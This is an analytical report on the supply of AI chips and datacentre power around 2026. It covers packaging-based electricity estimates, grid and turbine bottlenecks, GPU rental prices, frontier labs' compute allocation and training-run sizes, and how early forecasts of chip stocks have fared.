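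The IEA expects growth in datacentre electricity use to slow. It projects that total use will double by 2030, growing about 14% a year, and that use by AI-focused datacentres will triple, growing about 25% a year. Enlit reports that use by AI-focused datacentres grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA expects slower growth partly because it expects shortages to hold back construction. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks. The forecast therefore already assumes that both chips and power are scarce.

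Electricity demand from datacentres is also geographically concentrated, which world totals don't show. Datacentres use 25% of the electricity in Virginia and 15% in North Dakota, according to the American Public Power Association. A developer can be unable to get power in northern Virginia even when the country as a whole has plenty.

### From packaging capacity to electricity

De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*, estimated AI's electricity use from TSMC's production capacity. Technology companies don't publish how much of their electricity goes to AI, and Google has called the distinction between AI and other uses "not meaningful." But almost every leading accelerator of 2023 and 2024 needed TSMC's scarce CoWoS packaging, so TSMC's packaging capacity limited how many could be made.

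The calculation has five steps:

- Analysts put CoWoS capacity at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Nvidia and AMD used 57% of the two-year total.
- Dividing a wafer's area by the size of each package gives 29 of Nvidia's Hopper chips per wafer, or 12 of AMD's larger MI300s. For Blackwell, de Vries-Gao assumed seven, half of Morgan Stanley's estimate.
- Multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, 700 watts for a Hopper, gives 3.8 gigawatts for Nvidia and AMD. If the other 43% of capacity produced chips that used as much power per wafer, the total was 6.7 gigawatts.
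- The rest of the server adds 79%, for 12 gigawatts.
- Chips running at 65% of rated power, in buildings that need 20% extra for cooling and other uses, would draw 9.4 gigawatts on average, or 82 terawatt-hours a year.

Estimates of electricity use in 2025 ranged from 46 terawatt-hours for Nvidia and AMD chips alone to 82 terawatt-hours for all CoWoS chips, or 11 to 20% of the IEA's total for all datacentres in 2024. These estimates excluded chips made in 2025. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity that year, and de Vries-Gao calculated that average power demand could reach 23 gigawatts by December.

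Epoch AI's sales estimates are a good test of the middle steps because they start mainly from revenue instead of packaging. De Vries-Gao's method gives 5.2 million Nvidia chips for the two years, and the quarterly rows in Epoch AI's table add up to 5.1 million. Epoch AI counts far fewer of the older Ampere chips and more Hoppers, but the two totals for rated power are also within about 5% of each other.

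The assumption about the other 43% looks weaker. It adds 2.9 gigawatts, but Google's chips, probably the largest part of that 43%, total only about 0.95 gigawatts of rated power over the two years in Epoch AI's table. Many TPUs of that period used 225 watts each. So the upper end of de Vries-Gao's range is probably too high.

The table also applies this method to 2026, using the earlier estimate of about 1.2 million CoWoS wafers. Chips have changed since 2024, so it assumes that every wafer is used for Blackwell-type packages rated at 1,000 watts each. One 2026 column uses de Vries-Gao's cautious figure of seven packages per wafer, and the other uses Morgan Stanley's figure of 14.

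| | Chips made in 2023 and 2024 | 2026, 7 packages per wafer | 2026, 14 packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 454,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Rated power of the chips | 6.7 GW | 8.4 GW | 16.8 GW |
| Complete servers | 12 GW | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| Servers and cooling at full load | 14 GW | 18 GW | 36 GW |
| Average draw | 9.4 GW | 12 GW | 23 GW |
| Electricity per year | 82 TWh | 103 TWh | 205 TWh |

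The higher case seems closer for Nvidia's chips, since TSMC had largely solved Blackwell's packaging problems by 2026. But smaller chips from Google and Amazon lower the average, so the true figure is probably between the two cases.

These results are hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast that all datacentres will use 465 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025. If TSMC packages 2 million wafers in 2027, as estimated earlier, two years of chips would add between about 275 and 550 terawatt-hours. Even the lower figure is about 60% of the five-year increase, with three years of production still to come. Some of the new chips will replace old ones, but the chips of 2023 and 2024 use too little power for that to make much difference. Either the IEA's forecast is too low, or the chips will run much less than 65% of the time, or a shortage of powered buildings will lead TSMC's customers to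 cut their orders.

### Chips or powered buildings

On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked whether power for datacentres might limit AI. Wei said he worried first about electricity in Taiwan for his own fabs. He had asked the same question of a cloud company that buys from TSMC's customers. The company said that it had been planning its power supply for five or six years, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck," and that he should not pay attention to anything else. Wei added that TSMC had also looked at the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found everything "so far, so good."

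This evidence is second-hand, and the cloud company had a reason to play down any power shortage, because a buyer with nowhere to install its chips would probably receive fewer.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had given a very different account in late 2025, saying that the company's problem was a lack of powered sites to plug chips into, rather than the supply of chips. He was describing his own company, and saying this would not help him obtain more chips. But Microsoft is only one buyer, and its shortage of sites could have resulted from its own planning. Both accounts could also be right, since a company that buys more chips than it can house leaves fewer for rivals with empty buildings.

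Companies have a strong reason to finish a datacentre before its chips arrive. According to Epoch AI, the servers and networking equipment for a gigawatt of IT power cost $26 billion. Google writes such equipment off over six years, so leaving it idle for a year wastes more than $4 billion. The building and its electrical equipment cost $12 billion and last much longer. If they last 20 years on average, an empty year costs $0.6 billion. A sensible company would therefore accept some empty buildings to avoid storing chips, so chips waiting for a building probably indicate a construction problem.

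The best test would compare the number of chips delivered in a period with the number switched on, but no one publishes the second number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are online. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load. This estimate multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other overhead. *AI Chip Sales* uses a multiplier of roughly two, which would give 24 gigawatts. De Vries-Gao's figure for the end of 2025 comes to 35 gigawatts at full load. With that much uncertainty, several gigawatts of chips could be in storage and these totals would not show it.

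Electricity growth in 2025 provides a rough check on whether AI chips are being used. If buyers had switched on every chip as soon as TSMC packaged it, de Vries-Gao's figures imply that AI would have used about 89 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024. A six-month delay between packaging and use lowers that increase to 62 terawatt-hours. The IEA's estimate for all datacentres rose by about 70 terawatt-hours. That is consistent with a delay of several months, which is normal for shipping and installation, and gives no sign of a large stock of idle chips. But the IEA's method also relies on equipment shipments, so the two estimates aren't independent.

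For 2026 there are several estimates of new capacity, all of them rough:

| What it measures | Gigawatts added in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips packaged, in total site power | 18 to 36 | Depends on packages per wafer, and the last chips arrive in 2027 |
| US datacentres, Patel's forecast | about 20 | Covers only the United States |
| US datacentres, Sightline Climate | 12 expected, with 5 under construction in spring | Probably misses many sites |
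| Capex of four companies at $30 billion per gigawatt | up to 24 | Includes warehouses and unfinished buildings, but no other companies |

The totals don't show whether chips or datacentres are the limit. If the low estimate for chips is right, American datacentres alone have room for all of them, and chips are the limit. At the high estimate, the rest of the world would have to add about 16 gigawatts of datacentre capacity to house the remainder, and many chips would probably sit unused until datacentres were built.

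The evidence from individual companies is clearer. Microsoft still seems to be short of buildings or of partners who can supply them on time. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 it cut its capex forecast by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries." The cut was only 3% of its budget, and those suppliers could themselves have been waiting for chips. Patel says Google was short of N3 wafers, but de Vries-Gao notes that Google had also spoken of a "power capacity crisis" in the United States. Musk's companies had enough powered capacity to lease out Colossus 1.

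In China, chips are the clearer limit because export controls restrict what companies can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's datacentre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The main limit has also changed over time. Packaging held back the whole industry in 2024 and early 2025. In late 2025, at least one of the largest buyers had more chips than places to put them, and by spring 2026 the N3 shortage was again the main complaint.

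### How much of the 2026 construction is late

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 gigawatts of US datacentre capacity to open that year but found only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's datacentres had been delayed or cancelled.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) disputed the claim for SemiAnalysis in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, arguing that Sightline counted many projects that had a press release but no customer, equipment or grid connection. For example, the developer Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas that would open its first 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. SemiAnalysis never expected such projects to open that year. Over six months, its forecast for hyperscalers'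 own North American sites at the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its forecast for rented sites changed by less than 5%.

They also say that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. This may not be a fair comparison with Sightline's 5 gigawatts, which included only the part of its 2026 total that builders had started. A count of everything under construction also includes buildings due in 2027 and 2028. The five sites in the earlier table have nearly 5 gigawatts unfinished, and almost all of it could open after 2026.

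An unchanged forecast isn't necessarily accurate, either. Knuhtsen and colleagues count their prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of 2026 as a success, but when they wrote in June, it matched only the company's own forecast. Even so, SemiAnalysis's objection to counting press releases is convincing, and Microsoft's small cut in October looks more like a few late sites than the loss of half the year's construction.

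The delays they describe often have little to do with electricity. At a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, the developer DataOne promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December, because suppliers were late and the cooling equipment took longer to install than the building's shell. Such a delay leaves chips unused even if the grid has spare power.

Like TSMC's order book, grid queues overstate demand, because developers ask for more power than they will use. In April, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of this as phantom demand. Applications slowed after Texas began charging at least $100,000 for a study and requiring proof that the developer controlled the land. But serious projects still wait behind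 speculative ones, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection in several cities.

The OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, shows how the limit can change as a campus grows. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put its capacity at 0.3 gigawatts in April. By November it had 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.15 gigawatts in total at Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling, close to the 1.2 gigawatts planned for its first eight buildings. Oracle, which leases the site from its developer, Crusoe, has talked of up to 20 buildings. The Information reported that the grid could supply only eight for the time being, so more chips from TSMC wouldn't be enough to run a ninth.

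### On-site power and flexible demand

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas. A site might then open years earlier if the developer can get the equipment. Manufacturers such as GE Vernova have sold out their main product lines for three to four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and buyers now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. A company that ordered turbines in 2023 can use them in 2026, but one that orders in late 2026 may wait until about 2030.

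Gas can also bring new delays. The Stargate campus in New Mexico was to have two gas plants, one with 34 turbines of whatever models were available to buy. State regulators found that both plants could emit more nitrogen oxides than their permits would allow. In April 2026, Oracle replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and emit much less pollution. The fuel cells still needed a new pipeline. The state refused to let it cross public land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review.

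In June, Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis had moved its estimate for first power to 2029, a year after Epoch AI expected the entire site to be complete. Most projects of this kind are less advanced than their announcements suggest. The IEA tracked on-site gas plants by satellite and found many at an early stage.

Unlike most customers, AI datacentres also strain gas plants with sudden swings in demand. The power use of thousands of chips can rise and fall together within moments, faster than a turbine can easily follow. The IEA therefore considers batteries essential for the next generation of AI datacentres. Batteries absorb the swings and can also supply the site when the grid is short of power.

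That second use can get a datacentre connected to the grid sooner. A grid must be able to meet demand in its busiest hours, and it has spare capacity for most of the rest of the year. If a one-gigawatt datacentre agrees to halve its use during the 50 busiest hours, it gives up 25 of its 8,760 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.3%, and the grid needs 500 megawatts less capacity to serve it at the peak. The utility may then be able to connect it before new power lines or power stations are finished. Texas now requires large new customers to accept cuts of this kind, and Oracle has agreed to supply batteries to the Michigan utility DTE to support Oracle's demand there.

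An operator without batteries has to slow its chips to draw less power from the grid. It can pause a training run or postpone jobs that nobody is waiting for, but chatbot users still expect answers on hot afternoons, when electricity demand is often highest. A site that mainly serves users can offer less flexibility unless it can send their requests to another region. Flexible demand also does little to help a site that has no power line or is still waiting for transformers.

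## Prices, rationing and the split between training and inference

Prices are a better measure than wafer counts or power estimates of how badly buyers want more chips. An accelerator normally loses value as faster ones arrive, so a rising rent for an old one suggests that demand has outgrown supply. A shortage forces every owner of chips to choose who gets them and what to run on them.

### Rents for old and new chips

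*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on September 7 on Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing. The price had risen 22% in a month, even though the chip launched in September 2022. In the table below, the October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and the November prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

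| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Ornn | $2.69 | | | |
| September 7 | Ornn | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | |
| Mid-October | Index of actual rentals | $2.74 | | | |
| Mid-October | Median advertised rate | $3.53 | | | |
| November 28 | Implied rental price | | | $9.52 | $10.85 |

A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so at September's prices the H100 cost roughly a tenth more for the same arithmetic. Few people who could get a B200 would choose an H100 on those terms, unless they needed only one chip or had software tuned for the H100. 정 attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough of the newer chips.

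The size of the increase is much less certain. In mid-October the advertised rate for an H100 was 29% above the rate in actual rentals. If the rental index is comparable with Ornn's price, the H100 had lost most of its September gain within six weeks. Ornn's price had ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3 in a single month. The B200's 41% rise between September and November is larger than the 29% gap between advertised and actual H100 rates, but it is also calculated from two different series.

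*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) says GPU rents rose about 30% in the year to May, most likely because of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21% from October 1. Raising rates would be risky for a company with idle chips.

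Rental firms also pay more for memory, electricity and loans, which could explain part of these increases. The on-demand market is also small, since the biggest users own their chips or lease them for years, so a modest change in total demand can greatly change the price of the few chips left over. A rented GPU comes with a building and a power supply, so a shortage of datacentres would raise rental prices just as a shortage of chips would.

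### Memory prices

Memory is sold earlier in the supply chain, but demand for AI accelerators is only one influence on its price. In March, Chiam and colleagues described ordinary DRAM prices as skyrocketing, while suppliers had already agreed HBM prices. The analysts expected AI customers to pay more for HBM in contracts for 2027.

Some of the demand for ordinary DRAM also comes from AI. Each Nvidia Vera CPU has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. But cloud companies and other businesses were also starting to replace ageing ordinary servers, which would have pushed up prices even without an AI boom. Part of the HBM shortage comes from customers' specifications. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second per pin, and memory makers struggled to get acceptable yields at that speed.

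### Token prices and usage limits

Tokens keep getting cheaper despite the apparent shortage of chips. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) attributes the low prices to a glut, in which providers with spare capacity sell below cost to win customers. But in March 2026, the month that paper appeared, Chiam and colleagues reported that they couldn't find a small cluster to rent anywhere. Better models and software also lower token prices, even in a shortage. Chip rents are a better test of scarcity because they track the same chip over time, and they were rising in 2026.

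AI companies have also rationed computing through usage limits. Anthropic's tighter limits at peak hours are good evidence of a shortage, because a company that only wanted to stop losing money on heavy users could apply the same limit all day. OpenAI's closure of Sora is weaker evidence, because OpenAI might have closed an expensive video service even if it had enough chips.

Anthropic's accounts are also consistent with a squeeze that later eased. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year, and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports the second quarter separately. The third-quarter revenue figure comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and the compute figure for that quarter comes from You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x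 per year*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.07 |
| Third | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 |

Anthropic's sales grew much faster than its computing capacity in the second quarter, but more slowly than capacity in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slower sales partly on models that compared badly with OpenAI's, so the shortage may have eased because customers wanted less than Anthropic had planned for. The capacity figures also include computing used for research, which earns nothing in the quarter it takes place.

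### Who gets the chips

TSMC decides first who gets chips, when it allocates wafers. According to Chiam and colleagues, in 2026 it gave AI companies clear priority over makers of consumer electronics. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so each one brings in more revenue. They also account for most of TSMC's growth, while phone sales have little room to grow. AI laboratories' long contracts for computing make future orders easier to predict. But a large, established customer can still keep its allocation. Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple continued to dominate TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity.

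Further down the chain, buyers secure chips by taking on risk, as Nvidia did with its non-cancellable orders. Laboratories sign long contracts with the companies that own the chips. Forlini lists Anthropic's commitments from the prospectus for its planned share sale:

| Commitment | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity starting in 2026 or 2027 | $417 billion | 1 to 20 years |
| Capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | $125 to 150 billion | not given |
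| SpaceX, which now owns xAI | up to $120.5 billion | through 2029 |
| Leases for datacentres that partners will run for Anthropic | $125.2 billion | 5 years |

Forlini's headline total of up to $567 billion covers the first two rows. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is close to the sum of all four rows. Anthropic would take about 20 years to spend $800 billion at its third-quarter rate.

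These contracts carry a serious risk for Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay for the computing, while its customers can leave at any time. Its suppliers share some of the risk, since Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. But the prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and could put their own needs first, so even a very long contract may not guarantee chips in a shortage.

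The Colossus lease gives an idea of what a desperate buyer will pay. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If Colossus 1 accounted for the whole price, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 an hour per H100 equivalent, about twice October's market rate, even though a large tenant would normally expect a discount. The true premium is smaller because the price includes part of Colossus 2, and if that part were as big as Colossus 1, there would be almost no premium.

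Laboratories can also grow by taking chips from other users of AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. The rest runs other companies' models, recommends posts and advertisements, or does scientific work. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Until then, a shortage of new chips would limit the two companies less than it limits everyone else.

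University groups and small laboratories have no such contracts. A $372,000 computing grant would rent 64 H100s for 90 days at August's price, but only 52 at September's. A group might also fail to find a cluster at any price, as Chiam and colleagues did. Higher prices and scarcity mainly hurt researchers who want to train models or change how they work inside, because they need machines of their own. Those who only need to use models can buy tokens, which keep getting cheaper.

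Phone makers lose both wafers and memory. Chiam and colleagues expect companies that can't get enough N3 wafers to keep selling older designs for longer or to move straight to N2. They also calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to almost 80% of 2026's HBM demand, measured in bits. Because each bit of HBM4 takes the capacity used to make nearly four bits of ordinary memory, that would meet only about a fifth of the year's HBM demand.

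### One fleet, several jobs

A laboratory also has to divide its chips among different uses. The largest single job is usually pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text and can occupy tens of thousands of linked chips for months. Researchers use other chips for experiments, mostly smaller runs that test changes to the data or the model's design. Chips are also needed for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The remaining chips are used to serve customers, check for misuse and test new models, or are kept idle as spares.

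Chips can be moved between most of these jobs. Anthropic has built software that assigns work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. A laboratory that limits usage is therefore partly choosing to keep chips for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that laboratories publish how they divide their computing, and give a hypothetical example. In that example, research to make models more capable takes 64% of the computing and serving customers takes 21%, including 2% whose output goes back into training. Other research takes 4%, misuse checks take another 4%, and 7% is idle. A laboratory with this split could double its computing for customers by moving a third of the computing it uses for capabilities research.

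The example is invented, and the figures cited for real laboratories are often unreliable too. Xing writes that inference made up more than 60% of computing at the major providers in early 2025 and credits Epoch AI. But the reference is dated 2023, so it can't contain an estimate for 2025, and the claim has no traceable source.

"Inference" also has two meanings in these arguments: running a model for any purpose, or running it only for customers. Models run inference when they attempt tasks during reinforcement learning, and so do the agents that write a laboratory's code. Dean and Larsen count both as internal inference. A laboratory could therefore spend 60% of its computing on inference but only 20% on serving customers.

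In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a partial view of how one company allocates its computing. Safety work used about 6% of the computing that Anthropic spent on AI research and development during the week of July 13 to 20. Accounts conflict over what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research computing used by AI-driven projects. A Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), describes it as safety's share within those projects. Both figures cover only research computing, not the chips that serve customers. A single week can also be unrepresentative, for example if a large training run has just ended.

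Anthropic's revenue doesn't settle how its compute spending is split between training and inference, because a software business could do well with either a low or a high inference share. If serving customers took 21% of that spending in the second quarter, it cost about $1.2 billion, or 10% of revenue. If it took 60%, it cost $3.4 billion, or 29% of revenue.

### How much the largest run takes

The share of a laboratory's chips needed for its largest training run is easier to calculate. A B200 has a peak 8-bit speed of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 chips of that speed perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 73 days. A laboratory with a million such chips would need a tenth of them for the run.

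| Size of run | Chips needed for 73 days | Share of a million-chip fleet during the run | Share of the fleet's output over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | 10% | 2% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 100% | 20% |

A million chips is a reasonable estimate of a leading laboratory's fleet in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic at least 1 million. It expected both fleets to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would give them the equivalent of roughly 3 million and 1.7 million B200s. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would take twice as many chips as the table shows. A laboratory also can't devote its whole fleet to one run, because the fleet is spread over many sites and includes several kinds of chip. But 100,000 B200s need only 200 to 360 megawatts, and the largest AI datacentres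 already have several times that.

If chips run short, a laboratory can protect a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP by taking a little computing capacity from everything else it does. Experiments and customers would be the first to lose capacity.

Anthropic's disclosures in December suggest that its runs are smaller still. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the accompanying statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. He also calls compute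 perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

The cost of the run shows that the two statements are consistent. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 18 million B200-hours, which would cost $120 million to $170 million at the rental prices of September and November. That is less than 2% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter. Even several such runs would leave nearly all of that spending for other work.

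The word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ without contradicting it. The disclosure also covers only released models, and Anthropic has stronger ones in internal use. Even if Anthropic's largest run were ten times the stated figure, it would need only a tenth of a million-chip fleet.

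The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. A FLOP total can badly understate the machine time this takes, because generating attempts one token at a time uses a chip far less efficiently than pretraining does. If half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run consists of such generation at 3.5% utilisation, the whole run needs 55,000 chips for 73 days instead of 10,000 chips for the same period. That is still under 6% of the fleet, but it's enough to compete seriously with serving customers, because both need the same memory bandwidth.

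The gains from this stage can be large. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. A laboratory that is short of chips may therefore do better to use them for reinforcement learning than for a bigger base model.

Evidence that experiments are already short of chips is mixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, halving the compute for experiments would slow progress by about 27%. Tadepalli argues that extra research compute explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic that the evaluator METR had credited to AI.

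*Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written article on the dispute, reports that METR expected no significant shortage of computing for Anthropic's experiments over the next twelve months. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt limited only by "ideas & compute" and no longer by writing code. Tadepalli reconciles the two by arguing that Anthropic can add computing for research as it needs it. In a tight market, Anthropic would have to divert chips from serving its own customers or outbid other buyers for them.

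A chip shortage can still limit the size of the largest model, because larger models take more computing to serve. Training computation is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. If a laboratory uses ten times as much computing for a run and divides the increase evenly between the two, the model has about 3.2 times as many weights, and each token it serves takes about 3.2 times as much arithmetic. In Dean and Larsen's example, serving the same number of tokens would then take 66% of the fleet instead of 21%. If the training run grew from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, it would need only another 9% of the fleet for 73 days. Laboratories can avoid much of the extra computing for serving by using the large model to train smaller ones and serving those. But the small runs of 2026 may partly reflect a shortage of chips for serving, and laboratories with plenty of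 chips might have trained larger models.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If that run needs a tenth of Anthropic's chips and Dean and Larsen's example is roughly right, using those chips for inference would let the company serve almost 50% more tokens until the run starts.

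## Long-range forecasts that rest on chip supply

Forecasts of AI in 2030 usually include an assumption about chip supply, and small differences in the assumed growth rate compound. If chip output doubles every year from 2026, annual output in 2030 will be 3.6 times what it would be with 45% annual growth. Enough time has passed to check two older forecasts against what happened.

### Two early forecasts and how they have done

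In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow that year.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, drawn from many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
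| Delays as data passes through the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, was likely to be feasible. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the next. It estimated that one developer could devote the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100s to training, with a central estimate of 100 million. It assumed that a single company could obtain 10 to 40% of the existing supply, so the central estimate implies a world stock of 250 million to 1 billion H100-equivalents.

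The chip forecast is on course. Epoch AI's later estimates put the world's stock at about 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, the latest annual rate, it will reach about 50 million. It would then have to grow 1.5- to 2.1-fold a year to reach the implied range by 2030.

The power forecast looks too low. Epoch AI expected AI datacentres in the United States to grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, which would put them at 9.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The earlier satellite estimates imply 26 to 68 gigawatts worldwide. Even at the low end of that range, US capacity would exceed the forecast if it made up 37% of the total.

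Training runs, by contrast, have fallen behind the forecast. Meta used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and fourfold annual growth would bring that to roughly 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a tenth of that. The forecast was about what would be possible, so this doesn't refute it. A leading laboratory could do a 10²⁷ run with about a tenth of its chips, but at least one has put them to uses it considers more valuable.

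In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Colossus 2 already uses about 1.6 gigawatts including cooling. If the record for power use kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently, it would pass 9 gigawatts around the end of 2028. But the largest site that Epoch AI tracks will have only about 2.9 gigawatts when it is complete in 2028, so known building plans fall short of that pace.

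The other early forecast comes from AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its *Compute Forecast* modelled supply-chain bottlenecks and projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

At that rate the stock would have been 19 million at the end of 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower figure, "more than 15 million", but that was a minimum. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the figure dates from January 8, 2026, before most companies had reported their fourth-quarter sales. The AI 2027 path reaches 43 million at the end of 2026, a little below the 50 million estimated above. The stock then has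 to double in 2027 for the forecast to come true.

The result depends mostly on the annual growth rate. Global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that rate, the December 2027 total would have been about 270 million. The forecast's success so far is evidence for its supply model, but not for the scenario's predictions about what AI will do with the chips.

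Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) gives a much lower estimate of 64.8 million, which would require growth to slow to about 30% in 2027. Only three people had contributed to the estimate.

### Newer projections

Growth has already slowed from Emberson's rate of 3.3-fold a year to 2.6-fold, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026. Epoch AI expects growth to slow further because developers once rented the few chips they needed but now depend on new datacentres and fabs. At 2.6-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.4 years. Epoch AI's best guess about lead times suggests that the next tenfold increase will take a year longer, which would reduce average growth to twofold a year.

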